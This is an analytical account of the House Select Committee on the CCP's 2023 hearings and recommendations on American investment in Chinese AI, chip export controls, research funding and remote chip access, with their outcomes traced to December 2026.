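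The committee published its findings in February 2024 in a 68-page report that added a fifth firm, Sequoia Capital. Ji reported in the South China Morning Post that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese AI and chip companies. More than $1 billion of that went to over 150 chip companies, including more than $50 million to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which leaves roughly $2 billion for AI. The committee treated the five as case studies and thought it likely that other American investors had supplied billions more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Firms Backed ‘Problematic’ Chinese Companies, House Panel Says* (2024).

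Venture capital was also the smaller part of the money at issue. In May, Roger Robinson, a former Reagan official, had told the committee that Americans held more than a trillion dollars in Chinese shares and bonds, often unknowingly through index and pension funds, though he admitted that nobody knew exactly how much. Gallagher said this sounded to him like outbound investment too, and that hardly anyone in Congress was treating it that way.

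### What the 37 per cent measures

Citing another of his charts at the 26 July hearing, Krishnamoorthi said that 37 per cent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2022 came from transactions with at least one American investor.

The figure matches one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Ngor Luong and Emily Weinstein had studied deals recorded in Crunchbase, a commercial database. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* set out their numbers. They covered 2015 to 2021, a year less than the chart, but the percentage is the same and CSET is almost certainly the source. They found 167 American investors in 401 deals, out of 2,299 worldwide. Subtraction and division give the rest of this table:

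| Deals in Chinese AI companies, 2015–2021 | Number | Total raised | Average per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one American investor | 401 | $40.2 billion | about $100 million |
| With no American investor | 1,898 | $69.8 billion | about $37 million |
| All | 2,299 | $110 billion | about $48 million |

The 37 per cent is $40.2 billion divided by $110 billion. The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal with an American investor, including money from Chinese and other foreign investors. If an American fund contributes $5 million to a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. CSET could not tell how much of the total came from American investors.

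Americans therefore supplied at most 37 per cent of the money the companies raised. If they supplied a quarter of the money in the deals they joined, their contribution was about $10 billion, or 9 per cent of the total. If they supplied a tenth, it was under 4 per cent. Another reason for caution is that the deals Americans joined, only 17 per cent of all deals, were on average nearly three times as large as the others, and large rounds tend to have many investors.

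Krishnamoorthi described the figure correctly, but he introduced it as evidence that American capital was accelerating China's AI, so a listener could easily mistake it for the American share. Others dropped the qualification. In a July commentary, CNAS (2023), the think tank that had run the wargame, used a different count of deals and wrote that 243 American investors had "funded" Chinese AI companies with $40.29 billion. The committee's own $3 billion figure is better because it measures what particular firms invested.

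CSET's researchers also doubted that screening American investment would cripple Chinese AI in the long term. Most of the money invested in Chinese AI companies was Chinese, and the companies could raise more elsewhere, as Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of US Venture Capital Firms* (2023) noted. But the researchers thought the expertise and contacts that came with American money deserved more investigation. These are a stronger argument for restrictions than the money itself, since Chinese investors can replace American money more easily than they can replace an experienced American backer.

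### Pressing Commerce on chips

At a public discussion with Schmidt soon after the May hearing, Gallagher said many people had told him of a loophole in the October 2022 chip rules. China could still buy a processor with "97 percent of the functionality" of those it was not supposed to have, according to FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023).

The loophole came from how the rules defined a restricted chip. A processor needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept the computing performance, slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips to China. The slower exchange made the chips somewhat worse for training large AI models, because that training uses thousands of linked chips.

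On 28 July Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, asking her to tighten export controls. They said Chinese technology companies had found workarounds, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain technological edge over Chinese military* (2023).

A month later Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China despite the controls. On 6 September Gallagher called for an end to all American technology exports to both companies. Later that month he joined other House Republicans in pressing Commerce to cancel the licences that still allowed some sales. The phone cast some doubt on Schmidt's claim in May that hardware controls were "working well", although making a phone processor is far from matching Nvidia's AI chips in quantity.

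Commerce revised the chip rules on 17 October. It dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by their total computing performance and their performance relative to size, which brought Nvidia's modified chips under control. It also required licences for sales to dozens more countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. It asked for public comment on remote access, the renting of controlled chips over the internet, but imposed no general ban.

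The committee therefore got most of what it wanted on AI chips. How much it contributed is uncertain, because the loophole was common knowledge by the spring and officials were already working on an update. It got much less on Huawei. Commerce imposed no complete ban in 2023 and revoked some licences, including those of the American chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, only in May 2024.

### Paying for research

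Members agreed more readily on restrictions against China than on spending at home. In May, Kim asked Schmidt whether restriction or investment mattered more. Schmidt said he started from the view that a country that invests and innovates ahead of everyone else always wins, but he also considered well-targeted restrictions a reasonable strategy. His commission had recommended $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026, and he said the government was still spending $2 billion. He thought companies had plenty of money but universities could not afford the data centres that AI research now required.

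On 26 July Ro Khanna asked the Republicans' witnesses for their positions on federal research funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories and authorised large increases in research spending, set a target of $15 billion for the National Science Foundation. Khanna said the foundation had received about $9.8 billion the year before and that the Republican budget would cut it. The same budget cut $3.8 billion from the National Institutes of Health. Wolfe said he would not cut the health institutes. Evanina supported more money for research, provided that security funding rose with it. Khanna told Gallagher that funding was "more important than just the hearings" and asked the committee to recommend an increase.

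Kim pointed out that every Republican on the committee had voted against the CHIPS and Science Act and every Democrat for it. He wanted the committee to consider what domestic investment could achieve, and gave the example of technology that protects privacy. Gorman explained that hospitals do not share their mammograms, so researchers cannot use them to train AI to detect breast cancer. Privacy technology could let researchers use the data without exposing the patients.

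Seth Moulton said that foreign students earned more than 60 per cent of American doctorates in computer science, and that many could not stay afterwards. In one study of people with AI doctorates who had left the country, more than half gave immigration difficulties as their main reason. Wolfe suggested giving a visa or green card to everyone who earned a serious advanced degree, on condition that they stayed for a time. Moulton asked Gallagher for bipartisan recommendations to fix what he called a "self-inflicted wound".

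The Republicans gave two main answers. Michelle Steel of California said the parties could work together, and cited a lapsed tax break for research and development that the Ways and Means Committee had voted to restore with bipartisan support. Krishnamoorthi endorsed the idea in his closing statement. Andy Barr accepted some federal support for basic science but warned against a subsidised industrial policy that imitated Chinese central planning. He said America's advantage was its capital markets, and asked Wolfe whether more public money for science might displace private investment.

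Wolfe agreed with Barr that markets should be as free as possible, but said the government should still fund plenty of basic science "because the free market won't fund that". Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, also argued for funding it. He had been as critical of industrial policy as Barr, warning in May that companies would shift money from scientists to lobbyists once Washington began choosing strategic industries. But he said basic research was different because it gives private investors more discoveries to develop. He reminded the Republicans that McCaul's China Task Force had proposed doubling funding for it, and said that if the cuts continued, there would be nothing left for China to steal in a decade.

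The Democrats had the stronger argument on research, since the witnesses and an earlier Republican report both supported them. Barr's warning applied better to factory subsidies, but even Lighthizer, a critic of Biden's economic policy, had told the committee in May that he supported the CHIPS Act.

### Ground rules for AI weapons

Moulton, a former Marine, raised the danger of AI itself at both hearings. In May he asked Schmidt what would happen if China set the rules for AI in war. Schmidt described a weapon that fires automatically on warning of an attack. It could mistake a harmless signal for an attack and start a global war, which he called "the Dr. Strangelove scenario". Such a weapon would be destabilising even before anyone switched it on, because a rival who learned of it would have reason to destroy it first. He thought a first agreement with Beijing might be a "no-surprises rule",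 under which neither side would build a system that could kill everybody without human intervention. Moulton added that the United States should seek such agreements while it was ahead.

In July Moulton said AI weapons might become more dangerous than nuclear ones, because there was no international effort to restrain them. Gorman acknowledged that cooperation with the CCP was not high on the committee's agenda, but said the two sides needed ground rules in this area. She hoped other countries would adopt the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

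Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, disagreed. He said China broke agreements whenever it suited, so the only reliable guardrail was permanent American dominance in AI. Gorman doubted that any lead could be large enough to neutralise the threat, and proposed that the United States first agree rules with a coalition of other countries. Evanina thought it naive to expect Beijing to accept any American framework, but said a global consensus built around China might work.

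Gimenez had a serious point about verification, since inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles. But American dominance would deter only deliberate attacks, and Moulton and Schmidt were worried about a machine starting a war by mistake.

At the discussion with Schmidt, a reporter asked Gallagher about a proposal from people at OpenAI for an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Gallagher was sceptical and said Congress had other work to do first. He wanted it to examine the Pentagon's AI guardrails and perhaps extend them across the federal government, so that "you don't slow down or pause A.I. development" but a voter in northeast Wisconsin can be confident that AI will not destroy humanity. He also wanted to close the chip loophole, to "maintain our edge in this race", and to agree with allies on how to guard against extreme risks.

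Schmidt suggested that China's list of extreme risks might be the same as America's, and that nobody would know until the two governments talked. Gallagher answered that Americans would count a state's use of AI to control its citizens as an extreme risk, while Xi Jinping would count it as a goal. That difference doesn't rule out a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. Doshi and Wessel took a position closer to Schmidt's in November 2026, when they proposed a mandate for a renewed committee that included cooperation with Beijing on AI.

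## The December 2023 recommendations on technology and what became of them

On 12 December, 19 days before its deadline, the committee adopted *Reset, Prevent, Build*, a 53-page strategy that collected its economic proposals (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). The strategy's three pillars are to reset the terms of trade with China, prevent American money and technology from supporting China's military and human rights abuses, and build up American technology together with allies.

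Members adopted the strategy by voice vote after months of negotiation. Jake Auchincloss cast the only no vote because he objected to its protectionism, according to Swanson and Rappeport (2023), in *Lawmakers Call for Raising Tariffs and Severing Economic Ties With China*. Three days later, he and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, filed a separate opinion. *Parallel Opinion to “Reset, Prevent, Build”* (Auchincloss and Johnson, 2023) disagreed with the strategy's industrial policy and singled out recommendations that already had a drafted bill.

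Sources differ on how many recommendations there are. DLA Piper's *Analyzing the Report from the House Select Committee on Strategic Competition* (2023) gives 15, which is the number of headings. The headings contain 130 numbered proposals, some divided into lettered parts. Counting all the proposals and all the parts gives 166, which fits the "over 160" in Hogan Lovells' *The China Select Committee proposes comprehensive 2024 U.S. economic strategy*. Counting the parts but not the proposals they divide gives 153, the closest match to the "nearly 150" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Adopts Proposal to Reset Economic Relationship* (2023).

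The strategy also drew on a second wargame, an economic version of the April one. The committee played it in New York in September with bank executives, former officers and people from the mining and drug industries. The players tried to deter an attack on Taiwan with sanctions and found that the sanctions could do tremendous damage to the United States. The committee concluded that the country had to reduce its dependence on China before a crisis.

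### The dispute over normal trade relations

Permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) status gives China the ordinary low US tariff rates. Congress granted it in 2000, expecting China to become a market economy. The committee found that China had not done so and that Congress had given up its leverage for nothing.

The first draft called outright for revoking the status, according to Hogan Lovells. Some Democrats nearly revolted, ChinaFile reported. Fourteen farm groups protested in a letter, because Beijing usually retaliates against American agriculture. Agri-Pulse reported that they cited an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that retaliation would cut farm exports by 30 per cent. The firm had also put the cost to the American economy at $1.6 trillion over five years, in a study commissioned by the US-China Business Council, whose members do business in China.

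The final text asked Congress to "move the PRC to a new tariff column", phased in over a relatively short period, but specified no rates. It also proposed using tariff revenue to open other export markets, compensating farmers and exporters for Chinese retaliation, and reviving a lapsed retraining programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Enough Democrats then accepted the text, including some who had balked at the consequences. The softer wording gave them a reason to accept it, and the help for workers probably did too.

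At the meeting, where several Democrats heatedly criticised the proposal, Krishnamoorthi defended his support by saying it restructured tariffs and did not repeal China's trade status, according to The New York Sun. He later told ChinaFile that "we are not in the world of free trade with China anymore". He said successive presidents had already imposed tariffs and sanctions, so Congress should "call a spade a spade" and hope to return to PNTR one day.

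The second explanation was more candid. Gallagher said the new arrangement would give Congress an annual vote, so the status would no longer be permanent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the plan a "de facto repeal" and asked for more targeted measures, Newsday reported. Emily Kilcrease directs the economic security programme at CNAS, the think tank behind the April wargame. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary on the strategy, she also read the plan as a de facto repeal. She asked how the United States would square it with World Trade Organization rules and whether it would spoil trade talks with the European Union. She suggested that Washington could instead raise tariffs on goods such as chips and batteries and lower them on consumer goods.

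### Export controls for a whole country

On export controls, the committee adopted the position Gallagher had argued for in July. It found that the rules adapted too slowly to new technology and to military-civil fusion, and it wanted Congress to require the Commerce Department to control specific technologies for all of China, on the model of the October 2022 chip rules. AI was on the list, along with quantum technology, biotechnology, advanced materials and several others. Commerce would also:

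- refuse licences as a matter of policy for items it already controlled on national security grounds;
- cut off Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, and revoke the licences their suppliers held;
- apply Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, which could otherwise buy on a parent's behalf.

The State Department would negotiate a new export control group with allies, similar to the one that coordinated Western embargoes on the Soviet bloc.

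One proposal went much further, calling for officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy to review every product classed as EAR99 to see whether it needed controls. Kilcrease pointed out that EAR99 is the catch-all for nearly everything in the economy not on a control list, including "pencils, toothbrushes, my daughter's Taylor Swift poster". She recommended starting from the White House's list of critical technologies.

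Such a review would take up staff time at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and was already short of people. The committee recognized the shortage and asked Congress for more staff, better data systems and more help from the intelligence agencies. Caleb Withers of CNAS agreed that the bureau's resources had not kept pace with its mission, and he was particularly concerned about the smuggling of AI chips to China.

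The committee was more careful where it had listened to its witnesses. It adopted Lindsay Gorman's idea of a government centre to look for chokepoint technologies and proposed putting it in the Energy Department. Gorman had also warned that controls on lidar could help Chinese suppliers, and the committee asked the Commerce Department to find out whether they were needed.

The committee also asked the Commerce Department to decide whether RISC-V endangered national security. RISC-V is a free, open standard for the basic instructions a chip carries out, and designers can use it without a licence from a company such as Intel or Arm. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security doubted that the US government could do much about it. A nonprofit in Switzerland manages the standard, and about half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022 came from China.

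The committee wanted import duties on legacy chips, which the October 2022 rules did not restrict, to stop China from dominating the market. Kilcrease shared the worry but was "not sold yet on the remedy". She said a tariff might only make electronics more expensive for Americans. She added that American export controls were giving China a strong incentive to push into legacy chips by blocking its access to advanced ones.

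### Investment by sector and by list

President Biden had signed an order in August 2023 restricting some American investment in Chinese technology. According to Axios' *Congress wants to further limit U.S. investment in China* (2023), the committee called the order an important first step but thought it defined the restricted technologies too narrowly and exempted passive investments too generously. By then the committee was investigating BlackRock, the largest asset manager, and MSCI, the largest index provider, as well as the venture capital firms.

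The committee asked Congress to write the restrictions on outbound investment into law and extend them to more sectors. It also asked for a general ban on investing in any company on one of nine government lists, including the Entity List, or in that company's parents and subsidiaries. The ban would have closed the gap that let an American fund own part of Intellifusion, the surveillance company. Sector rules complement the lists because they can stop money from reaching start-ups that officials have not yet identified.

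Other proposals would have affected ordinary investors. Private equity firms and workplace retirement plans would have had to disclose their holdings in companies from "foreign adversary" countries. After a one-year grace period, investors would have paid tax on profits from China at ordinary income rates, which are usually higher than capital gains rates.

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign firms could take any market share American companies lost through new restrictions (Congressional Research Service, 2024). This objection is weaker against investment rules than against export controls, because a venture fund that stays out of a Chinese start-up loses no chip sales. Kilcrease (2024) raised a broader objection in January 2024, telling a House financial services panel that many American investments in China posed no security problem and should go ahead, and that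 officials had to be able to administer and enforce any new programme. But the committee had support from at least one finance trade group, the American Securities Association, which welcomed its strategy and urged Congress to adopt it.

### Universities and American AI

The committee said China exploited the openness of American research to acquire technology without paying for its development. It asked Congress to bar American institutions from research with Chinese organisations involved in military work, identified from existing government lists, including an Air Force list of Chinese defence laboratories. Universities would need an export licence to use certain controlled equipment in joint projects on critical technologies with partners from adversary countries. Applicants for federal research grants would have to disclose five years of foreign ties.

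A ban that names laboratories is easier for a university to follow than a general warning about China, and it casts less suspicion on Chinese students. The disclosure rule is broader, since it covers ties to any organisation in an adversary country, military or not.

To keep the United States ahead, the committee asked Congress to fund the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Energy Department's Office of Science, with priority for fields such as AI. Ro Khanna had wanted the committee to recommend an increase, but the request gave no figure and committed Republicans to very little. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that, by one estimate, the foundation was getting 30 per cent less than the CHIPS and Science Act had authorised, and he expected the shortfall to continue.

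Seth Moulton got even less on immigration. The committee proposed granting work permits to technologists working on defence projects who come from close allies, and updating a list of shortage occupations that had not changed since 1991. It did not propose the visas for foreign graduates that he and Josh Wolfe had discussed.

The proposals on AI were surprisingly interventionist for a committee so worried about losing a technology race with China. Commerce would write rules on risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, monitoring after release and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Officials from the four departments could restrict the open release of an advanced model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, if they decided the model could perform tasks relevant to national security. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers of the most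 sophisticated open models would have to report them to Commerce before release.

Withers thought regulation would strengthen America's standing to criticise China's use of AI. He was more hesitant about open models. He wrote that openness brought broad benefits, but that nobody had found a reliable way to prevent misuse of a released model, so it was reasonable to plan for future models whose risks outweighed those benefits.

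### Renting a chip instead of buying it

To illustrate the committee's proposal on remote access, suppose a Chinese AI company wants a thousand controlled Nvidia chips to train a model. Nvidia needs a licence to send them to China, and since October 2023 it has also needed one to send them to the company's subsidiary abroad.

So the company rents the same chips from a data-centre operator that is based in another country, has no Chinese owner and has bought them lawfully. The Chinese company sends its data and code over the internet, trains the model on the chips abroad, and receives the finished model the same way, so no chip enters China. The 2023 rules left this route open because they controlled the shipment of goods. Fist explained that the department's power over services such as cloud computing was limited to the activities of "U.S. persons".

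The committee asked Congress to require three things:

1. Commerce would write a rule to stop American technology from powering large computing clusters for foreign adversaries, and to prevent remote access to controlled chips.
2. American cloud companies would have to verify who their customers were.
3. Those companies would report to Commerce any customer from an adversary country that rented more than a set amount of computing power.

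All three would apply if an American company owned the data centre in the example. If a foreign company owned it, the customer checks and the reporting would not apply, leaving only the Commerce rule.

Fist thought this approach was balanced because the largest AI models could easily serve military purposes. He worried that the limit might gradually fall until it covered every Chinese customer. Chinese companies would then have more reason to buy Chinese chips, and Washington would lose its leverage over their supply.

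Commerce took almost three years to close the route. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The operator in the example now needs a licence for its chips if it supplies that much computing power to Chinese customers, even if the chips stay outside China. Like the committee's proposal, the rule depends on the amount of computing power supplied, so it is not the ban on all Chinese users that Fist feared.

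### What became law

Gallagher wanted Congress to pass a large China bill in 2024. Without one, he told Swanson and Rappeport, companies would face a succession of executive orders with wildly different rules. Congress passed no such bill that year, and the main technology and trade proposals have since had different outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome by December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Put limits on outbound investment into law | Congress enacted a programme for a few sectors and countries, to last seven years | December 2025 |
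| Control remote access to advanced chips | Commerce requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | 19 November 2026 |
| Tighten chip controls by statute | Congress is considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill | Pending on 3 December 2026 |
| Move China out of normal trade relations | Members have introduced bills to revoke PNTR; Congress has not passed one | From 2024 |

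The investment law is the committee's best result on technology, but it is much narrower than the committee recommended. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* describes it as narrowly targeted, and as the first act to set up a specific programme for restricting outbound investment.

The committee was one of several forces behind the law. Congress had considered such rules for years, and Biden's order came four months before the strategy. Other members introduced two investment bills in 2023, one of which went into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The committee kept up the pressure. In December 2024 Moolenaar, by then its chairman, joined Andy Barr in introducing another investment bill, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *More on CCP Economic Aggression*. But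 this doesn't show that the law would have failed without the committee.

The remote access rule has a similar history. Commerce had asked for comments on the problem two months before the committee made its proposal, so the idea was already under discussion.

The link between the recommendations and later legislation is clearest on permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), although no bill on it has passed. Moolenaar cited the committee's 2023 finding in a committee statement when he introduced his bill to revoke China's status. Among measures that did pass, the strongest example is the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, which the committee's leaders helped write.

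In early December 2026, lawmakers were still seeking President Trump's approval for stricter chip controls, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The House Select Committee on the CCP had added to the case for stricter controls in April, when it published an investigation into the legal and illegal ways China obtains advanced AI.

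### Are the chip controls slowing China down?

The best evidence that the limits on chipmaking equipment are working comes from hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. The obstacle is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. This is what one would expect if the limits were working, although a comparison of two sites cannot separate their effect from that of Nvidia's long head start.

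Chinese models look much stronger than Chinese data centres. In 2023 the committee worried that China would exploit open American models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing lab Moonshot, led all open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

This is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. A company that wants to keep its access has reason to sound alarmed, but if the forecast is right, the rental route that Commerce left open in 2023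 has let Moonshot release major models roughly twice as often as it could have without it.
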